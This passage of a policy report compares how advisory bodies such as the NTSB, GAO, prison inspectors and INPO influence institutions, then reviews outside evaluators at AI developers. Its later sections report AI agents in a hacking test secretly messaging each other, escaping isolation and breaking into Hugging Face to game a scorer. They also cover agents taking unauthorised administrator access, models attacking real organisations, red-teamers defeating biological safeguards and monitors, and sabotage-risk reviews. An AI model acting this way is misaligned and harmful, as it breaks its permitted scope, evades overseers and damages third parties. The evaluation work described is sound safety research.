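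In Afghanistan, donors paid most of the police budget, but EUPOL controlled little of that money. The NATO training mission had 778 trainers and 2,825 contractors at the end of 2011, when EUPOL had 330 international staff. Donors paid police salaries through a separate fund, which devoted $506 million of its $524 million budget to them in 2013, according to the European Court of Auditors. Stopping those salaries during an insurgency would have been a severe penalty, but it would also have endangered the donors' own troops and plans, so the threat was probably not credible.

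These cases suggest that a reward must be believable and depend on a short list of important changes. Governments or large customers wanting to support embedded evaluators could therefore ask AI developers for a few specific fixes instead of general compliance with a long list of commitments. The cases do not prove that stronger outside pressure would have made the advice work, because every mission had weak leverage and there is no successful mission with strong leverage for comparison.

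### Whom the auditors blamed, and how the missions' defenders replied

For Kosovo, the European Court of Auditors blamed local circumstances first, because the courts and police had started from a low base and the new authorities gave too little priority to the rule of law. It also criticised the EU for unclear objectives, poor coordination and inadequate staffing. For Afghanistan, the auditors blamed insecurity, corruption and the turnover of officials, along with the mission's weak planning and handovers. For the Sahel, they cited difficult conditions, vacancies, unsuitable purchasing rules and a lack of practical guidance from Brussels.

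The auditors did not recommend giving the advisers executive powers. But this is little evidence about whether such powers would have helped, because the auditors' task was to examine how the EU managed its missions. They could tell Brussels to recruit more people, but not tell Kosovo's politicians to stop interfering with judges. Reports of this kind will therefore give more space to staffing than to the host country's politics, even if politics matters more.

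Staffing alone cannot explain the results in Kosovo. EULEX had more people than it needed in both customs and the police overall, but its advisers largely succeeded in customs and had only modest success with the police. Police and prosecutors did not adopt common case reference numbers, which would have taken few resources and helped each know what the other was investigating. The auditors saw this as a sign of insufficient political will. More advisers would not have made the reference numbers easier to introduce.

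Defenders of the missions argued that the aims had been unrealistic. EU governments asked EULEX to help ensure that Kosovo's police, courts and customs were free from political interference and met European standards, without defining how to measure progress. EUPOL had to help build a civilian police service in a country that had almost no functioning police force and was still at war. A mission could make a very bad institution noticeably better and still fall far short of such aims. EULEX staff had raised expectations further by publicly encouraging people to expect rapid action against corruption.

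The EU's governments similarly responded to the Kosovo audit by saying that numbers alone could not measure the effect of EU help, which depended on local politics and on what local authorities did, according to the European Parliament's *Special report 18/2012 (2011 discharge)*. EU diplomats also complained, according to Bruxelles2's *The report of the Court of Auditors on Kosovo* (2012), that the audit described the situation in 2011 and left out later improvements, including a narrower set of objectives. Both objections are reasonable, but the first would excuse almost any result, so a mission that cannot be judged by numbers still needs some other test that it could fail.

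Gustaf Wessberg, the auditor who led the Afghan review, told Andrew Rettman of EUobserver that the money was "well spent", given the extremely difficult conditions. The mission cost close to €400 million up to the end of 2014, almost a third of it for security. His report's verdict, "partly effective", sounds less favourable. The two judgements are compatible if the alternative was a police force with no civilian training at all, but nobody measured that alternative.

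The EU auditors found several useful projects in EULEX's advisory work in Kosovo, including one that improved planning in the border police, as well as the good results in customs. Some critics were more negative than this evidence justified. *Peripheral comments on the EU audit report on Kosovo*, a commentary from Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso, took the main finding to be that EULEX's advisory work was generally ineffective.

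Praise from governments deserves similar caution. In May 2019 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, said she was satisfied with what the mission in Niger had achieved. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *The Common Foreign and Security Policy under test in Niger* noted how much her view differed from the Court of Auditors' report, then the only assessment of the mission. Officials and security forces in Niger and Mali also spoke well of the missions, but people who receive free courses and vehicles have little reason to complain. An AI developer's praise for its evaluators would be weak evidence for the same reason, especially if the evaluators had never delayed a release.

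### Auditors who could also only recommend

The European Court of Auditors can't order EU governments or officials to follow its advice either, and its three reports provide a small test of whether such advice is followed. In 2012 it recommended that future missions have their own legal status. Because EULEX lacked this status, its head had to sign agreements personally and could face legal action over the work of some 2,500 people. The mission in Niger, set up earlier that year, waited 18 months for legal status. The mission in Mali had it from the start in 2014, so it avoided many of Niger's early problems.

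The auditors cannot take all the credit, because the European Commission had asked for the same change in June 2012, four months before they adopted their report. The auditors' advice may have helped officials who already wanted the change.

Advice on staffing had much less effect. The European Court of Auditors said in 2012 that future missions should operate with all their authorised staff, and in 2015 it again asked for missions to be close to full strength. The EU's diplomatic service accepted the recommendations in both reports, but in 2018 the auditors found that the missions in Niger and Mali had filled only about three-quarters of their posts on average.

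The diplomatic service could easily accept the advice because national governments had to supply the police officers and judges, and would have had to manage without them at home. The same could happen inside an AI developer if its safety team accepts a recommendation that only the product team can carry out. An evaluator should therefore ask who will have to give up staff, computing power or time, and get that person's agreement before counting the recommendation as accepted.

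## Standing bodies that recommend but cannot order

Some bodies that can only recommend are permanent, have strong rights to look inside institutions, and return to the same ones for decades. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. HM Inspectorate of Prisons inspects prisons in England and Wales. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators set up and pay for, reviews their plants in private.

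| Body | Right of access | Follow-up | Latest published uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Legal right to enter accident sites and obtain records | Assesses recipients' replies until it closes each recommendation | 82% of closed recommendations |
| GAO | Legal right to federal agencies' records | Checks each recommendation at least once a year | 77% after five years |
| HM Inspectorate of Prisons | Legal right to inspect, usually unannounced | Repeat inspections and shorter progress reviews | Counts on its website; at Swaleside prison, no concern from 2023 fully addressed |
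| INPO | Membership agreements with nuclear operators | Repeat reviews and continuous monitoring | None |

### From a crash to a new maintenance manual

On 4 September 2022, a de Havilland Otter, a small seaplane, was cruising near Mutiny Bay in Washington State when its nose suddenly dropped and it hit the water, killing all ten people aboard. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, a lock ring was missing from the device that adjusts the horizontal part of the tail. Without the ring, a nut unscrewed, the device came apart, and the pilot could no longer control whether the nose pointed up or down.

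The NTSB sent recommendations to the American and Canadian regulators and to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The manufacturer changed its manual so that mechanics must fit a new lock ring whenever they repair or dismantle the device, instead of judging whether the old one can be reused. It warned all operators about unapproved moisture seals that could make the device harder to assemble correctly, and asked them to report any they found. It also wrote clearer assembly instructions with extra checks. On 15 April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash, the NTSB judged these steps adequate and closed the three recommendations that had prompted them.

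All three changes required the manufacturer only to revise a manual and send a message. The NTSB's account of the closure also describes what the manufacturer wrote, but not how many Otters still fly with unapproved seals.

Advice that is more expensive to follow takes longer to adopt, even after a much worse accident. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Within six weeks the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations about a helicopter route that ran too close to the path of planes using one of the runways. The transport secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

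The final report, a year after the crash, made 50 recommendations. One was to require equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. Simulations showed that this equipment could have alerted pilots 59 seconds before the collision. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reported in July 2026 that the NTSB was still urging lawmakers to reconcile two competing bills. Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chair, insisted in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that preventing another such crash required all 50.

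Investigators also prompt changes without formal recommendations. The NTSB recorded 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025, compared with 131 new recommendations. For example, after a light rail vehicle hit the barrier at the end of its line in Pennsylvania, the operator worked with investigators and cut the approach speed from 15 to 5 miles per hour. The total overstates investigators' influence, because it includes some actions that began independently of NTSB investigations. But it suggests that an evaluator who talks to engineers every day could prompt many safety changes that never appear in a count of recommendations.

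### Companies inside the investigation

The NTSB's staff cannot know every aircraft as well as the people who built it, so the NTSB makes manufacturers, airlines and unions "parties" to its investigations. Parties supply technical experts but may not send lawyers or insurers. The experts work in teams under NTSB staff and help establish the facts. Parties may propose conclusions, but the NTSB alone decides the probable cause of an accident.

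Critics object that these experts work for companies that the victims' families may sue. An expert can protect his employer without lying, by steering the team towards pilot error or failing to mention a test that nobody else knows about. His employer also learns early what the investigators have found.

One case suggests that parties to an investigation cannot easily avoid blame. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a Boeing 737 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), were both parties to the investigation. The NTSB nevertheless attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and found that ineffective enforcement by the FAA had contributed. But four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the plane, which left little room for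 another explanation. A company's experts would have more influence where the physical evidence was ambiguous.

The NTSB can also punish a party that breaks its rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's findings for giving reporters information that was not yet public. At an AI developer the positions are reversed, because the company can cut off an outside evaluator's access.

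### What the published rates count

The NTSB reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That share has hardly changed for years. It was almost 82% when the NTSB had issued about 12,100 recommendations, according to AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*.

In 2025 the NTSB closed 43 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard, 36 of them as acceptable, a rate of 84%. This rate leaves out every recommendation that is still open, including those the recipient has refused to follow. At the end of the year, another 197 were open with responses that the NTSB considered unacceptable. A high average can also include a regulator that acts on very few recommendations. Trains' *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reported a journalism centre's finding that the federal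 railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations.

GAO's method is stricter. It takes all the recommendations from one year's reports and checks several years later what share of them agencies have carried out, so a refused recommendation lowers the rate. GAO staff verify what agencies tell them, for instance by obtaining documents, and a senior executive reviews each claim of success. Partly completed recommendations do not count as carried out.

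Until 2024 GAO measured the share of its recommendations that agencies had implemented after four years. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, the last four-year rate was 70%. GAO then switched to five years and reported 77%, still short of its 80% target. More than half of the rise probably came from the change of method, because in GAO's past data uptake typically grows from 70% after four years to 74% after five. Agencies can also take longer than five years to act. In 2016 GAO recommended minimum opening hours for the call centres that serve student borrowers, and the Department of Education introduced them in 2024, too late to count in either rate.

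GAO also has more support than an embedded evaluator will have. Congress requests or requires nearly all of GAO's work and sets the budgets of the agencies GAO audits. After GAO reported that the Navy had started building a new class of frigate before finishing the design, Congress withheld about $1 billion, the cost of one ship. GAO's 77% therefore shows what advice can achieve when its main reader controls the recipient's budget.

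An implementation rate gives every recommendation the same weight. GAO credits its work with $62.7 billion in financial benefits in 2025, and more than a quarter of that came from better fraud checks on a single loan programme. Those checks count no more towards the rate than a paragraph on how to report fraud, which another agency added to a guide for disaster grants on GAO's advice.

Some recommendations are so modest that carrying them out may change nothing. After a ship's anchor struck an oil pipeline off California in 2021, the NTSB asked the federal pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging companies to manage safety more systematically. The regulator published it in March 2025, and the NTSB lists the recommendation as adopted, though the bulletin did not require companies to act.

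Difficult recommendations can stay open while easier ones raise the implementation rate. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) shows that the Treasury carried out four of 34 high-priority recommendations in about a year. This is not comparable with the 77%, because GAO lists only recommendations that an agency has not yet carried out. But listing the most serious recommendations separately at least keeps easy successes from hiding them.

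Suppose an embedded evaluator makes ten recommendations to an AI developer. Carrying out all ten would remove all the risk she has found, which she estimates at 100 units. Eight are easy, such as rewriting the incident policy or training staff to read the monitor's alerts, and each would remove 2.5 units. The ninth is to stop agents from changing the company's own code without human approval, and the tenth is to postpone the next release until the monitor works. These last two would remove 40 units each.

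The company carries out the eight easy recommendations and refuses the two hard ones. Uptake is 80%, but 80% of the risk remains. If the company had carried out only the two hard ones, uptake would have been 20% and 20% of the risk would have remained. The evaluator could have raised uptake to 100% by leaving out the two recommendations she expected the company to refuse, and 80% of the risk would still have remained. If the company was already planning four of the easy changes, her advice removed only 10% of the original risk.

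An evaluator whose reputation or next contract depends on uptake has a reason to recommend what recipients will accept. The NTSB's steady 82% uptake rate could mean that its advice is consistently good or that its staff have learned what recipients will accept. Uptake figures are also less reliable when the adviser learns of progress mainly from the recipient. The NTSB closes recommendations largely by assessing what recipients tell it, whereas prison inspectors return to check for themselves.

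### Prisons that inspectors keep returning to

HM Inspectorate of Prisons is well equipped to advise but has no enforcement power. Its inspectors usually arrive unannounced, survey prisoners, and publish what they find. Its *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) describes its role as showing what needs to change, "but we cannot enforce it". If a prison is in a very bad state, the chief inspector can issue an Urgent Notification, and the justice secretary then responds publicly within 28 days with an improvement plan.

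The inspectorate issued four of these notifications in the year to March 2026. Swaleside prison received the lowest possible score in all four areas assessed and had not fully addressed any of the concerns inspectors raised in 2023. Woodhill received its second notification because it had deteriorated since 2023 despite substantial extra support. Webster noted that inspectors judged 70% of the 40 adult prisons inspected that year "poor" or "not sufficiently good" at keeping people safe.

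Some places did improve. When HM Inspectorate of Prisons returned to Altcourse prison in July 2026, it found that managers had invested in health care and improved staffing and access. A review of Harmondsworth immigration removal centre also found it much better than before. These cases show that failure is not inevitable, but not whether the inspectors' advice caused the changes.

The inspectors' public criticism often falls on people who cannot fix the problem, so a damning report can embarrass a governor without solving it. According to HM Inspectorate of Prisons, governors need permission from senior officials to spend more than £500 on a single item. Lincoln prison had been waiting seven years for new boilers while it spent heavily on hired equipment. At Manchester, planning permission for windows that would help keep out drones took far too long.

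A prison has no customers to lose, unlike the Cambodian factories that sold to reputation-conscious buyers, and courts keep sending prisoners there whatever inspectors write. The prisons' record therefore probably understates what published evaluations could achieve at an AI developer.

### The case for keeping reviews private

INPO publishes far less about individual plants than the prison inspectorate does about prisons, yet many people in the nuclear industry credit it with making plants much safer. Utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

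INPO's review teams include experienced staff from other plants, who know where problems tend to go unnoticed. The teams watch operators and maintenance crews at work. If they find a large enough gap in performance, INPO writes up an "area for improvement", as its executive Jeff Place explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Between visits, INPO collects data on equipment, power output and incidents, which lets managers compare their plant with the rest of the industry.

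The head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026). Operators may tolerate this because the results stay within the industry. A shift supervisor can tell a colleague from another plant that his team skips a procedure, and the admission won't appear in the newspaper. The reviewers can also write bluntly without alarming the public.

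INPO keeps its reviews private, but it rates each plant and shares the ratings with the chief executives of other utilities, so executives with poorly rated plants have to face their peers. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributed INPO's success to this involvement of chief executives and to harsh private reviews, rather than to penalties or public embarrassment.

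The executives care about one another's plants because a serious accident at any of them could ruin the whole industry. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. American law also requires all reactor owners to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible plant's insurance. The blogger Devanney calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and argues that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. Camacho claims more cautiously that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference in deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

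INPO therefore has more power than its voluntary membership suggests. Its members gave it "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on individual companies, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. INPO keeps its findings secret from the public, but some of the people who can hurt a badly run utility see them. In terms of the earlier decision rule, this small audience can impose a large loss on the utility.

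INPO also works alongside a regulator, the NRC, which keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can shut a reactor down. Rees described how, for years, the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania failed to respond adequately to INPO's criticism. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after discovering that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left. Rees concluded that peer pressure works partly because the regulator is there, so his book is poor evidence that private advice would work without one.

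Reactors have become more reliable. Claims Journal reported that they ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and more than 90% of the time in each of the three years before 2010. Camacho cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. Because every utility joined INPO, researchers have no similar American plants outside it to compare.

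Following INPO's advice also tends to be profitable, as it was for the Indian textile firms that took their consultants' advice. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so preventing one protects a utility's profits as well as the public.

INPO has less influence over newcomers. Only one of nine companies in a government programme to build new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully, partly because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Several of these start-ups have never built a reactor, so they have not seen the savings that persuaded the utilities. Meanwhile, the NRC's head has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan for fewer government inspections. If the NRC goes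 ahead, INPO's success will have helped to reduce those inspections, which were probably one reason INPO worked.

AI developers have some reason to care about each other's safety, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them. But utilities mostly served separate areas and had little to gain from a neighbour's trouble, whereas an AI developer might win customers when a competitor postpones a release. Its chief executive might then prefer the competitor's problems to become public. Private ratings shared among AI companies would probably have the force of INPO's ratings only if insurers, large customers or a regulator acted on them.

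## What outside evaluators have changed at AI developers so far

AI developers have no equivalent of INPO, but since 2025 some have let outsiders attack their safeguards, read their internal safety arguments and work in their offices. The published accounts come from the developers or from evaluators who usually had to let the developer review the text. They describe many repairs but few cases in which an outsider checked that a repair worked.

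### Repairs after government testing

In 2025, government bodies in Britain and the United States, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested OpenAI's products under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what followed.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and kept testing it after its release. CAISI's team found two security flaws. The team first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then devised an attack that succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

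This is one of the clearest cases of an outsider causing a change at an AI developer. OpenAI didn't know about the flaws before, and it fixed them too quickly for the fix to have been part of another plan. The decision was also easy, because the fix took a day and an attack would have harmed OpenAI's own customers.

UK AISI had much deeper access to OpenAI's systems. From May to August 2025, its staff attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning text of the models that monitor users. It also switched off individual protections so the testers could examine the others separately. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and in response OpenAI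 changed the product, how it enforced its rules, and how it trained the software that detects forbidden requests.

UK AISI kept attacking the improved versions, so its staff could see whether the repairs worked. According to OpenAI, they concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, an attack that worked on a wide range of forbidden requests required sophisticated techniques, and developing it set off many alarms. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, so the improvement may not be entirely due to UK AISI.

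### Seventeen recommendations on an open model

Also in 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. Before the release, OpenAI retrained copies of the model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. METR (2025) reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

OpenAI wanted recommendations only for additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, and only if it could carry them out within 14 business days. METR read a draft paper and test transcripts, questioned the researchers, and made 17 recommendations, six of which it considered urgent.

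OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, made up of five of the six urgent ones and three of the other 11, apparently because it considered one urgent recommendation only partly carried out. For example, OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version of a biology test that had overestimated their performance. METR checked the urgent items against OpenAI's published paper, which is better than relying on the company's word but less thorough than inspecting the experiments.

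The urgent recommendation that OpenAI did not fully follow was to give clear criteria for classifying a model as "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI replied that it judges each case as a whole. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks but did not disclose them. According to OpenAI, an internal group had already concluded that gpt-oss-120b remained below "High".

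Writing down criteria takes less work than running more experiments, but publishing them could constrain OpenAI far more. If a later model crossed a published threshold, OpenAI would find it harder to release that model without stronger safeguards. The company therefore accepted most of the urgent advice about how to measure risk, but not the advice that could have limited its later decisions.

OpenAI's limits on the review also make the rate of uptake less informative. OpenAI had ruled advice to postpone the release out of scope, so rejecting such advice could not lower the rate. Readers cannot tell how much METR's review changed OpenAI's paper. Comparing drafts is probably the most direct way to find out, but OpenAI considers drafts confidential. It asked METR to remove a passage that mentioned differences between a draft and the published version.

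### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR could say more about drafts when it reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage by its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR the full text, an internal critique and sample test data, and its staff answered questions in writing and in interviews, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

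An early version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues with Anthropic's report, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the final 12 were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23. METR credits Anthropic with addressing many of these, though METR may have dropped others for different reasons. METR also recommended summarising evidence that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic then added some information about how its newer models differed from earlier ones.

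METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that the tests might miss some kinds of misaligned reasoning. It recommended tracking incidents, running more tests and filtering training data. The models were already in public use, and the documented changes were to Anthropic's argument, not to how it trained or monitored them. A more accurate risk report could still lead to safer decisions later if managers rely on it.

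Reviews of this kind have since become routine. For its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public version omits and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR expected the public text to follow the revision. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents, and found several weaknesses. The researcher got past existing monitors with modest effort, but METR (2026) judged that this would be very hard for current models.

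In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, METR warned that outside testing just before a release could not show whether models were merely learning to evade the company's monitors. Finding out would require deep access to internal systems. On the same day, agents inside OpenAI gained administrator access to an internal software service without permission. METR had no way of seeing this because it had tested the model remotely.

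### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its role on 21 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

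People at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. One team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June. These warnings did not reach the right people or lead them to act. An embedded evaluator who had heard from the team might have taken its warning to senior managers, though she might equally have failed to grasp its importance.

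Two outside reviews of OpenAI were under way within about a week of its disclosure. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA reported that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

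The researchers found several weaknesses and described them in a 61-page private report. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In October, they published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose anything OpenAI removed.

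The review probably led to repairs, since the weaknesses were new and OpenAI had the details. But OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring system during the review, which assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, so the expansion might have removed some weaknesses anyway. OpenAI said the findings helped strengthen safeguards during the expansion, but only people who have seen both the private report and the later code can judge how much.

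### Six days inside the investigation

The other review dealt with the incident itself. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate cases where AI agents act against human intent. The next day it agreed with OpenAI to examine the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI (2026) announced the assessment the same day and said it would inform the company's own technical report.

The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what reasoning they produced and whether they tried to hide their actions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), six resembled questions METR had proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. METR had also proposed asking how training produced such behaviour and whether it was part of a broader pattern,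 but the agreement left both out. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, wrote in a summary of the same title that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs was also out of scope.

The three investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI had never intended to release. The agents seemed to be attacking Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but in their messages they treated these answers as useless because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this.

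OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site but invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They interviewed nine researchers. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in their second draft that this material was incomplete, OpenAI gave them more, bringing the total to about 1,300. They then traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

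The additional transcripts are good evidence that an evaluator can get better access by stating the limits of its review. OpenAI could have published its own report and left the gap in METR's, but it had publicly invited METR in, so an obviously incomplete investigation would have reflected badly on OpenAI too.

The investigators also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes and once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack, and the team could not rule out that it had misled them. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the result "not exactly a complete study".

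OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR also admitted that it had considered whether harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing judgements. It stood by its conclusions, but its admission supports the earlier concern that the hope of future access can influence an evaluator who takes no fee.

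The investigation's effect on OpenAI's practice is hard to identify. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company used the team's work in its own analysis but also had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings. OpenAI then isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to the kinds of tests involved in the incident. It also told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alert is false. METR's agreement did not allow it to recommend or assess these changes.

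The investigation had a clearer effect on what people outside OpenAI could learn. Without it, they would have had to rely much more on the company's account of why its agents attacked another business. On 30 September, METR's president gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate, which, unlike METR, can help change the law.

### Incidents during outside tests

Some Anthropic models also attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that all four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

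Anthropic then gave METR broader terms for an investigation than OpenAI had. It agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, compared with six days on site at OpenAI. METR was still investigating in early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By 23 November, it had not listed a report among its publications, so nobody can yet say whether the broader access produced better findings or changed anything at Anthropic.

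On 3 August, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test that UK AISI was running. OpenAI responded with plans for clearer rules on stopping tests and reporting incidents. The report helped change practice, but partly by exposing a danger in evaluation itself. More outside testing of models that can hack will create more opportunities for such accidents unless testers improve their controls.

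### Which changes can evaluators claim?

OpenAI made its most expensive safety decisions of 2026 after incidents involving its models and tests of them. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, which it said caused significant costs and delays. In September it shelved the next version of Astra, GPT-6.1, because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks, ITPro reported. According to Reuters, internal tests revealed the problem.

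| Change at OpenAI | Reported trigger | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent fixed in a day | CAISI's attack | Found the flaws |
| Stronger biological safeguards | Repeated attacks by UK AISI and others | Found weaknesses and tested the repairs |
| Extra tests of gpt-oss-120b | Advice from METR and other reviewers | Recommended tests and checked the published results |
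| Fixes to internal monitoring | Review by METR and Redwood | Found weaknesses but had not verified the fixes |
| Tighter isolation and monitoring of research | Hugging Face incident and Astra's capabilities | Helped analyse the incident, with repairs out of scope |
| Pause in training and largest run on hold | Concerns about security and alignment after the incident | None given in OpenAI's account |
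| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Internal tests | None reported |

The Hugging Face incident changed almost every factor in the earlier decision rule at once. OpenAI learned that its safeguards were weaker than it had thought, further publicity became almost certain, and a penalty became more likely. An evaluator's report could have had some of these effects, but seldom as strongly, because it would have had to persuade executives who had not seen an attack that one might happen.

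Government pressure also grew during the summer. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details about the incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. These demands may have influenced how much OpenAI published on 26 August. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies became public only around the end of September, and California sued in November, citing 80 alleged incidents. Neither can explain the August repairs unless OpenAI expected legal trouble, which it may well have after its agents broke into another company.

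Staff were another source of pressure. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, publicly warned that evaluators were losing the ability to test models, and other employees presumably shared his worries. Managers may have acted on private complaints. Evaluators' own influence could also be hidden, because the 61-page report is confidential and OpenAI's staff may have taken advice from the researchers informally.

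Evaluators may therefore have contributed to the pauses indirectly. The monitoring review ended on 11 August, and OpenAI's plan for resuming work relied heavily on better monitoring. If the review showed managers that the old system was less reliable than they had believed, it could have made them more cautious about restarting. This is plausible, but OpenAI's account gives no evidence for it.

The public record so far shows that evaluators can get AI developers to fix specific flaws, run additional tests and correct their risk reports. A fix is easiest to credit to evaluators when the company didn't already know about the flaw and fixed it quickly. This fits the idea that advisers succeed by supplying knowledge, and it fits the NTSB's and GAO's records on easy and difficult recommendations.

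None of the published accounts shows an evaluator persuading a company to delay a release or stop a training run. But the accounts mostly show a lack of attempts rather than refusals, so whether evaluators could do this is largely untested. OpenAI excluded the decision to release gpt-oss-120b from METR's review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low, and the Hugging Face investigators could not assess OpenAI's plans. A convincing success would be a developer holding back a model after an outside evaluator objected, even though the developer's own tests had cleared it.

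## The terms on which evaluators are being let in

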